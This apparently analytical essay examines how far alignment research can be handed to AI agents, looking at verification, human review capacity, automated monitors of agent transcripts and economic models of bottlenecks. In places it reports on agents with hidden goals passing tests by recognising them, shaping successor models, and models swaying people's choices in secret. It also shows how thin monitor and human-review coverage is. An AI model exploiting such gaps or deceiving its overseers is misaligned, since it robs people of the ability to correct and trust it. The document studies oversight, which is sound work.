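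The last idea is to judge research partly by what produced it. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent one. The detective would learn nothing from the same story if a superintelligence had told it. For this reason, Carlsmith aims only for AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers, which could then help with anything beyond that. He argues that if people working alone could solve alignment, they must be able to recognise good work of that standard. But he cautions that people usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying, and may lack that reason with an AI.

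Carlsmith's plan has gaps, several of which he points out himself. Experiments are harder to design for philosophy and forecasting, where correct answers are scarce. Experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standard the AI would have to meet. A safety case for the first automated researcher would itself be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this wouldn't need major conceptual advances, but he doesn't rule out needing them.

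Bowkis and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on skills to carry over. Suppose a developer trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent won't have learnt to measure it either. People also can't confirm that a skill has carried over to a task if they can't recognise success on that task. Skills may carry over differently from difficulty two to three than from one to two, and the experiment wouldn't reveal the difference.

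### Is checking easier than doing?

Carlsmith's plan depends on people being able to recognise good research that they didn't do. People usually argue that this is possible because checking is easier than creating. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku puzzle takes much longer to solve than to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but it takes little time to see whether it works. Leike applied the principle to AI in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in code, but they can more easily tell whether a possible bug that a model points out is real.

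John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this intuition comes from a biased sample. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces it to computer science, particularly to NP, a class of problems roughly defined by having solutions that are easy to verify. Checking is easy for these problems because they were selected for it. The website example has the same weakness. Anyone can see that the site loads, but it takes an expert to find out whether it leaks passwords, and even an expert may miss the leak.

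In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth disagrees with what he takes to be fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view, that checking work is generally easy. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that make his life worse but that a buyer wouldn't notice. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect sales. He expects similar unnoticed flaws when people delegate alignment to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want or what to look for. He still thinks delegation has a real chance of success, though he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

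The discussion under the essay contains a closer parallel to safety assessments. A hundred workers each build one part of a product that works only if every part does, and the company gets one attempt. If the product fails, a worker still doesn't know whether their own part was to blame, because finding out would be a large and expensive project. Likewise, even seeing the final result may not show which piece of research was wrong.

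Other readers objected that people benefit enormously from goods and expertise they can't fully evaluate. Someone who buys an imperfect refrigerator still does much better than someone who tries to build one. Delegation is worthwhile as long as checking the work is easier than doing it. One reader added that the main danger is code a reviewer wrongly feels sure about, since a good reviewer will ask for an explanation of code they can't understand.

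This defence works well for research whose mistakes waste time or money. An organisation that uses a thousand agents to repair known faults benefits if most of the repairs work and tests expose the rest. The defence works less well for the decision to release a powerful system, where being better than the alternative may not be good enough. Leike's example has a similar limit, because a person can confirm a bug that the model reports, but still doesn't know whether the code is sound if the model reports nothing.

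### Which results can stand without judgement

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different research in mind.

| Kind of result | What can confirm it | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A repair for a known fault | A benchmark, plus a test the agent hasn't seen | Whether the tests capture the fault |
| A finding about how a current model behaves | Repeating the experiment and testing its predictions | Whether the experiment measures what researchers think it does |
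| A theorem about AI systems | A proof checker | Whether the definitions fit real systems |
| A claim that a method will work on a more capable model | Trying it on the next model, if that is safe | Whether the next model is similar enough |
| An overall safety assessment | Nothing conclusive before the model is in use | Which evidence counts, and how much of it overlaps |

Carlsmith's argument is strongest for the first three kinds of result, which agents can produce and confirm in large numbers. For these, an organisation with more compute should get more research that it can rely on. Wentworth's objection applies to the whole right-hand column, but a mistake in the top three rows usually leads to a poor experiment that someone can repeat. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with the last two rows, where a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

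Adding researchers doesn't necessarily solve the problem in those rows. People have to make the judgement, at least for now, but they may all judge badly for the same reason, like the nine reviewers who shared a misconception. The same is true of people who rely on the researchers. One reader of the note on unsafe tests compared today's politicians and company heads with the US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

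Working from different assumptions may help more than adding people or agents. In the example of the ten studies, if one small team showed that the model could recognise a test, the estimated risk would return to 50%, because a schemer would have passed all ten studies as easily as an honest model. An organisation that ran another thousand studies while assuming the model could not recognise a test would still believe the risk was close to zero.

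## How much AI research can one person direct and review?

Even when people can judge a result well, judging it takes time. An organisation's oversight capacity can therefore be measured in projects:

projects a year = researchers × hours available per researcher ÷ human hours per project

Suppose a researcher works 2,000 hours a year. She can handle 50 projects a year if each needs 40 hours of her attention, or 500 if each needs 4 hours. Buying more agents does not raise these limits, but hiring a second researcher doubles them. Few researchers could spend all their time on supervision, and one who spends half the year on meetings, teaching and her own reading can handle half as many projects.

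This limit matters only to an organisation that can pay for that many projects. Wen and colleagues' project cost $18,000, and at that price 50 projects cost $900,000 and 500 cost $9 million. A group with a budget of $180,000 per researcher could afford ten projects per researcher. At 40 hours each, those would take a fifth of a researcher's year, so the group would run out of money long before its researchers ran out of time. A developer that spent several million dollars per researcher would run out of researcher time first, unless its projects needed only a few hours each.

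### How often people have to step in

People working on a project spend their hours directing the agents, correcting them and reviewing the result. Better agents need less correction. Anthropic reports that on the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

Oversight capacity grows more slowly than this suggests. Suppose directing and reviewing a task take one hour in total, and correcting it, when needed, takes another three. The average task then took 3.2 human hours at the old correction rate and takes 1.7 at the new one, so each person can handle 1.9 times as many tasks. Even if agents never needed correcting, each task would still take an hour of human time.

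The 76% also depends on another copy of Claude, which judged whether each session succeeded. If a user accepted faulty work without noticing, the judge might well have counted the session as a success.

People step in about as often in ordinary scientific work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. They did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise, so the hardest parts of a project probably take more oversight than the average suggests. Two of the three authors work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there.

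### Seven months of reading from a few weeks of agent work

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of commercially available agents a scope, which could be one narrow topic or a whole field, along with scientific papers, software and an instruction to keep making progress. The researchers contributed no scientific ideas and corrected no results. Their earlier tools had required them to check each result before the work continued, and they found that this mostly left the agents waiting for them.

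Within a few weeks, agents running on one machine produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation theory and physical science. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, and the rest were notes or parts of a long summary. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. The whole collection ran to about 1,700 pages. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, though the first four weeks' usage would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

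Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that checking each of the 53 items would take three working days, which comes to about 160 days, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. This is only an estimate because they hadn't finished the review, and they think three days is short for a careful check. At 24 working hours per item, a full-time reviewer could check 83 items a year. If the agents kept producing 53 items every four weeks, keeping up with that one machine would take about eight full-time reviewers.

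The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. No one knows how much of the rest is correct, new or useful. Some items may repeat published work, and a reviewer who discovered this early would need less than three days.

Scientists who use AI for only part of their work report a much milder problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and 45 minutes, so checking could take a good deal of time and still leave most of the gain.

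These are scientists' own estimates, and a company that sells AI tools led the study. They are consistent with the swarm study if each result takes a fairly constant time to check. A scientist who produces a fifth more work can find the extra hours to check it, but one whose agents produce years' worth of papers in a month cannot.

### What happened when a company doubled its code

The best long-run evidence comes from programming. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company gave its developers unlimited use of AI coding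 tools.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of this came from changes that affected the whole company, and He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Because more people were also submitting changes, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

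The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines the human-review percentages with the growth in volume, assuming that both start from the same period.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
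|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so careful review seems to have grown with headcount. Human reviewers approved the rest of the extra code without comment or did not review it. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, since its reviewers had not become faster.

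Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool by the end of that period, rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The 20-fold figure overstates the growth in total AI spending because it leaves out an earlier tool that the company was phasing out. Review was probably only one of several reasons output grew so much less than spending.

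The lighter review did no obvious damage. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Even before the target, people had approved half of all pull requests without comment, so much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues note that they did not measure undetected bugs, service failures or whether code had become harder to maintain.

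AI-written code doesn't seem to need less attention per change. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developers' other changes of similar size, though they went through the same number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds.

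The pattern in open-source AI research code is similar but weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some AI-written code leaves no trace, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

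### How much of this applies to alignment research?

Reviewing a pull request is a much smaller job than reviewing a study. The median change at He and colleagues' company was 61 lines long, and software failures are usually noticeable, so people can undo a bad change. Benchmarks offer similar protection to an alignment team that repairs known faults, but not to one that claims a method will work on a more capable model. Reviewing the second team's work as lightly as the company reviewed code would be much riskier.

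Human hours per result could be very low where a score exists. Reading the estimated 2,000 to 3,000 items behind the benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' ten faults would take 33 to 50 hours at a minute each. The agents tested roughly 1,600 methods, so that is less than two minutes per method. Reading each method for half an hour instead would have taken 800 hours. People still had to study the winning methods, but there were only a few.

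Open-ended alignment studies probably take at least as long to check as the papers in the swarm study. The swarm's results were mostly mathematical, so a proof checker could verify some of them, but an alignment reviewer often has to judge whether an experiment measures the right thing. A reviewer can approve an agent's experiment code without making that judgment, so even the figures for AI research code are weak evidence of how carefully anyone examined the conclusions.

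*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that nearly half of the scientists in the Google survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This problem is less relevant to alignment research. A chemist may have to wait for laboratory time to test an idea, but most alignment experiments run on computers, so agents can test many ideas themselves if there is enough experiment compute. The backlog would then consist of finished experiments that nobody has interpreted.

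None of these studies recorded how many hours people spend on each alignment project, so the 4 and 40 hours in the opening example are only illustrations. The true figure may be below 4 hours for a repair with a good benchmark and well above 40 for a study used to decide whether to release a model.

### Sampling, trusting and leaving work unread

Suppose agents produce 500 studies a year and one researcher has time to review 50 of them properly. Suppose also that 70% of the studies are sound, though she doesn't know this.

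She could review 50 at random. If she finds 35 sound ones, she knows which they are and can estimate that between 57% and 83% of the others are sound. The precision of that estimate depends mainly on how many studies she reads, so she would learn almost as much about a batch of 5,000 by reading 50. Sampling therefore lets an organisation with more compute get more usable research from the same staff, as long as it can tolerate a known rate of error. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the work AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the check whenever the models change.

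Sampling works poorly for rare but serious errors. Even if all 50 studies she reads were sound, up to about 6% of the remaining 450, or 27 studies, could still be wrong. She also won't find every error in the studies she reads. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts.

She could instead read the studies where a mistake would do the most harm. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed already do something similar, using AI to decide which code changes deserve most of their attention. Having AI rank the studies would make better use of her limited hours if it ranked them well, but she could no longer use the ones she read to judge the quality of the rest.

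If she trusted the agents and signed off on all 500 studies, her recorded output would rise tenfold, but about 150 of the studies would be unsound and she couldn't tell which. If their errors were independent, a conclusion that depended on three of these studies would have only about a 34% chance that all three were sound. Her signature would add no information to what the agents had already claimed, yet, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, outsiders can't tell from a signature whether anyone did the review.

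Something close to this happened in the swarm study. The agents reported that they had certified a result for 269 of 289 standard test problems in optimisation. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the certificates passed the audit. The audit didn't show that any of the other 81 results was false, but a person who had signed off on the original figure would have vouched for them without valid support.

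She could also leave 450 studies unread. Code often goes unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though somebody may have looked at them without leaving a comment. Unread research can still be useful, because anyone who later needs a result can look it up and check it. But checking takes human hours, and until someone does it, nobody knows whether the result is right. Other agents may use the result before then, and an error could spread into later studies.

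Trusting the agents and leaving work unread both inflate any count of papers or results. He and his colleagues found the same problem with their company's target, the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the speed-up but not the loss of human review. If one organisation published all 500 studies unchecked and another published only the 50 it had reviewed, the first would look ten times as productive by a count of papers, but the second would know which of its findings to rely on.

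## Will the human share of the work shrink as models improve?

Organisations are adding AI agents quickly, which makes people scarcer relative to AI labour. But better models also take over tasks that only people could do before, so each project needs fewer human hours. Whether people remain the bottleneck depends on which change is faster.

### A race between more agents and less human work

Tadepalli treats AI research as many interdependent tasks, so a lot of progress on one can't make up for none on another. In this model, gains in capability reduce the human share, h, by letting agents do tasks that only people could do before. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more work on tasks that agents can already do. Tadepalli compares these gains to population growth among automated researchers, because they add AI labour and leave h unchanged. Doing an automated task better also counts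 as efficiency, since the model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

Gains in efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, agents finish their tasks faster and then wait for people. If only capability improves, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks, and output can't exceed the combined labour of people and agents.

People stop being a special constraint once the human share is no larger than their share of all the available labour:

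h ≤ H / (H + A)

H is human labour and A is AI labour, both counted in researcher-equivalents. As long as people can finish every human-only task and still have time for others, an extra researcher adds no more than an extra agent that works equally well.

The threshold falls as an organisation adds agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, people would supply 1/6.7, or 15%, of the labour, and the human share of the work would have to fall below that. With 100 agent workdays per human workday, it would have to fall below 1%.

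Above the threshold, both inputs matter to some degree. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to one unit of human labour, using the model's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution (σ).

| AI labour | Human share | Output | Gain from doubling staff | Gain from doubling agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 68 | 23% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 315 | 85% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 7,800 | 10% | 75% |
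| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,960 | 0.2% | 99% |

If AI labour grows 100-fold and the human share stays at 10%, output rises less than fivefold, and extra staff become much more valuable than extra agents. If the human share falls to 1% in the meantime, output rises more than 100-fold and agents matter more than staff.

The balance between the two stays the same if the human share, h, shrinks in proportion to A^(σ−1). With σ at 0.61, h has to fall by about 24% each time AI labour doubles, for example from 10% to 7.6%. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), h would have to halve.

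### How fast each side is moving

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones agents can do, so Tadepalli estimates the human share indirectly. A model's time horizon, as measured by METR, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Judging by how long people took on METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a human share of 10% would fall to about 0.8% in a year.

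AI labour has been growing too. Tadepalli's central estimate is that a given amount of compute does about 2.5 times as much work each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. An organisation that kept pace with both would have about eight times as much AI labour after a year. The human share of its work would have to fall to 44% of its earlier level to keep up, and Tadepalli's estimate implies a fall to 8%. Even at the low end of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the share would fall to 37%, which is just enough.

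These averages can hide sudden changes. OpenAI reported in July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold increase in AI labour calls for a sixfold fall in the human share, but the trend above gives only a 3.5-fold fall in six months. In such a burst, people become scarcer relative to agents even though agents are learning their tasks quickly. The burst can't last, because the share can't exceed 100%.

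A more serious problem is the assumption that longer tasks are harder. Some of the work alignment researchers still do is short. In the *TASTE* study, judging whether a proposal deserved a four-month project took about ten minutes, yet most of the models did no better than guessing. The length of task a model can complete could grow from hours to weeks without removing that kind of work, so the human share of alignment research will probably fall more slowly than estimated.

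### Can AI progress accelerate without more people?

If the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed, AI labour would grow only through efficiency. For AI progress to keep accelerating, two conditions would then have to hold in Tadepalli's model:

λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

A 1% improvement in AI technology raises AI labour by η% and cuts the human share by μ%. The parameter β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. Each doubling of all the research done so far has to more than double the supply of AI labour. To escape the human bottleneck, it also has to more than double the ceiling that human-only tasks put on output.

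On Tadepalli's central estimates, such a doubling cuts the human share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling 11-fold, but it increases AI labour only 2.1-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Too little AI labour was the only obstacle in 37%, and the human ceiling was the only obstacle in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from several sources and periods.

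This points towards compute as the eventual limit, but the model leaves out experiment compute and always keeps the human share above zero. It also describes AI research as a whole, and alignment research could have a smaller μ because more of its tasks lack a score.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI progress currently feeds back into further AI progress. In their model, human labour becomes a bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of research, for instance because they lack research taste. They don't estimate the size of this effect, and they list research taste among the things that later models should include.

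Acceleration would sustain itself in their model if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle one would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

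The gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

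They also offer another way to estimate the middle number, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to inference by 0.15 to 0.3. That factor reflects how much a better model is worth relative to more copies of the same one. Even at 0.3, inference would have to take just over half of research spending to reach the threshold. Developers don't publish that share.

AI may also speed up some parts of research and not others. If a system's total cost comes from two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, unlimited progress on that one would at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in work that is easy to verify, such as making trained models run more efficiently. Such progress could continue for some time without making AI much better at the alignment work that people still do.

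### What Anthropic's index measures

The most direct evidence that people are doing less is Anthropic's index of the work that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

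With an index of 26%, the human share may differ from 74%, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads and approve the results, while agents do large parts of most other work. Suppose people spend 10% as long as they used to on the work that Claude leads, and 50% as long on the rest. The human share is then about 40%, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2.5 times. If Claude led all the work under the same supervision, the human share would be 10% and the limit would be 10 times. A larger speed-up would require people to spend less time supervising.

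The weights make the trend harder to interpret. When agents take over most of a task, staff spend less time on it, so the task may count for less in later versions of the index. Pistillo and colleagues add that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every step, and they want developers to publish the ratings for each kind of task.

METR assessed this from outside, though it had to rely on evidence from Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Agents also did best on well-specified tasks in the alignment studies.

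People seem to be slowing the agents down. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. The waiting may not waste much compute, because a waiting agent uses little, but it gives developers a reason to remove people from more steps.

### Having AI review the work

Developers already leave most of the reading of agent transcripts to AI. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see at most 0.0001% of all transcripts. At OpenAI, people saw between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding agents' transcripts. These monitors mainly look for harmful behaviour. Developers publish much less about how AI checks whether research conclusions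 are right.

Automated review handles more reading than any human team could, but it leaves people dependent on the AI that decides what they see. Suppose the 100,000 flagged transcripts include 90 serious problems and the monitors missed another 10. If people read 50 flagged transcripts at random, they have only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the 90. Whether they find a serious problem therefore depends almost entirely on how well the second AI filter chooses the 50. If the filter, the monitors and the agents are versions of the same model, they may all overlook the same problem.

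Testers can plant known faults and count how many are missed. Apollo Research has done this with the monitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. Other industries routinely test their staff this way. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how often staff spot them.

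Human review can also be too slow. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reads 50 a week would need almost two years to read them all. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough.

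### Proofs and debates

Formal proof can remove nearly all the human checking. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take a person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. Nobody had to read them, because a computer verified the result. But mathematicians had stated the question precisely long before. In alignment, people would still have to settle the definitions, which is the hardest part, so proof would reduce the human share less.

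Debate between AI systems could help with questions that no theorem covers. An opposing system looks for flaws in an argument, and the human judge only has to decide whether a flaw it describes is real. People advised by a single AI may need such an opponent. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured.

Debate still requires a human judge with time and sound judgement. It might let each researcher check more studies, but the total number checked would still grow with the number of researchers. Debaters that run on the same model may miss the same objection, and a good objection may not persuade a judge who shares the field's misconceptions. Debate should therefore be better at catching careless mistakes than the systematic errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

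### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers could instead train agents on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to problems without them. If it did, agents would gain the judgement that people now supply, which none of the other remedies would achieve. The evidence doesn't yet show that it would. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* states that its results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

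Carlsmith sees one reason for optimism about empirical alignment research. Biology, physics and computer science face similar problems in judging AI-produced work, and companies will have a commercial reason to solve them. The same problems also slow the automation of capabilities research. But Carlsmith adds that mistakes may matter less in other fields, so a solution good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. Science as a whole might also become easy to automate only after AI progress has used up much of the time available for safety work.

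This concern is about relative speed, the main question in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. In Tadepalli's model, small differences in the human share have large effects. If the human share of capabilities research fell tenfold while that of alignment research halved, the ceiling on capabilities output would rise about 370-fold and the ceiling on alignment output about sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues think progress on easily verified tasks could spill over into harder ones, for example if agents discovered a way for models to learn from much less data. This would narrow the gap if it happened early.

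### Handing research over to AI

An organisation can also choose to bring the human share to zero. Pistillo and colleagues call this process handoff, and it ends when AI systems develop their successors without human direction or approval. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Handoff is furthest along in doing the work and least advanced in making decisions, since people still set the broad directions and approve model releases. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push developers further, because each step that people keep slows the work more as the other steps get faster. They conclude from developers' own forecasts that handoff could be complete in 2027 or 2028.

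Handing the remaining human tasks to agents removes the bottleneck whether or not the agents do them well. In Tadepalli's model, humans stop doing a task only once AI can do it. A company under pressure might hand over a task earlier, and its recorded output would rise even if its conclusions became less reliable.

The risk grows when the agents help to build the next model. If an agent with hidden goals influenced the training or testing of its successor, the successor could inherit those goals and be more capable of pursuing them. Pistillo and colleagues say that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so a developer could unknowingly hand research to an agent with hidden goals. Agents without hidden goals could still make the unintentional errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

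Developers could keep some decisions in human hands, such as starting a very large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want them to publish a list of these decisions and to test whether the people responsible judge for themselves. A developer could run this test by submitting deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many the staff reject. Few rejections would mean that staff were only signing what the agents had decided, so the human step would slow the work down without making it much safer.

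### Are institutions the real bottleneck?

All these remedies assume that better AI, or better ways of using it, will remove the limits. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), disputes this. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim for automated alignment, that the field's productivity depends on AI capability and so will grow along with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters infer from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

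Several facts from other sources fit this view. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated its own human review step. METR's assessment of Anthropic was supposed to verify how much compute went to safety, but that check was dropped partway through. A more capable model wouldn't fix these gaps, because managers have to decide to do the work and let outsiders examine it.

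The claim seems too strong for open-ended research, though. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired known faults, but experts rejected two papers it wrote. Better institutions might have caught the flaws sooner, but they wouldn't have improved the agent's judgement about what to do after a failed experiment. The argument fits best where agents can already do the work and organisations can't direct or check enough of it.

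The paper's most useful challenge to the race described above concerns timing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier developers grow two- to threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could add only 40% to 70% to its staff in six months, and the new reviewers would still need training. Agents' share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold over six months. If the critical period comes, a developer would have to rely mostly on the reviewers and procedures it already had.

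## How much would human bottlenecks change each sector's share of alignment research?

An example with two sectors shows how far off the compute-share model could be if human work remains a bottleneck.

Suppose frontier developers employ half of all alignment researchers and spend 95% of the compute that goes into alignment research. Outside researchers are the other half and have the other 5%. These figures are illustrative. With a human weight (h) of 0.1 and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the earlier production function for human and AI labour becomes

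Y = 1 / (0.1/H + 0.9/A)

H is a sector's human labour and A is its AI labour. Human labour totals 1, split equally so that each sector has 0.5. AI labour is measured in the same unit, so a total of 20 means agents do 20 times as much work as all the researchers could do alone.

At that total, developers have 19 units of AI labour and produce 1/(0.2 + 0.047), or about 4.0. Outsiders have one unit and produce 1/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.9. The outside share is therefore 18%.

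| Total AI labour | Developers' output | Outsiders' output | Outside share | Compute-share model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 18% | 5% |
| 200 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 41% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 49% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that outside researchers can rent models about as good as the ones developers use themselves.

### Why abundant compute makes headcount matter more

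Neither sector can produce more than H/h, which is 5 for both. With 100 units of AI labour, outsiders reach 96% of that limit. Developers have 19 times as many agents and reach 99.8%, so their advantage in compute gives them only 4% more output. In the top row, where agents are scarce, the same 19-fold advantage gives developers 16 times the output.

In a simplified example, a university group and a developer's team each have ten people, and each person can properly judge one finished study a week. If the university's agents finish 3 studies a week and the developer's finish 57, the university can use all 3 but the developer can use only 10. If both then get ten times as much compute, their agents finish 30 and 570 studies, but each organisation can use only 10. The extra compute has closed the gap in usable studies, although the developer still has 19 times as much compute.

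Current conditions may be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. In the example, developers reach OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday when total AI labour is 3. The outside share is then about 8%, or 17% if the human weight is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The 5.7 figure covers all of OpenAI's research, and alignment teams may use more or fewer agents.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

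As people become less necessary, the split moves back towards the compute-share model. If the human weight falls to 0.001 while total AI labour is 2,000, the outside share is about 17%. Each sector's maximum output is 500, but outsiders produce only 83 with their 100 units of AI labour, while developers produce 396.

That 17% is close to the 18% in the second row of the table, where AI labour is a hundredth as large and the human weight is 100 times as large. When σ is 0.5, the split depends almost entirely on the product of AI labour and the human weight, so if AI labour grows 100-fold while the human weight falls 100-fold, the outside share hardly changes.

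The elasticity matters even more. The next table keeps the human weight at 0.1 and shows the outside share for different values of σ.

| σ | Total AI labour of 1 | 20 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 5% |

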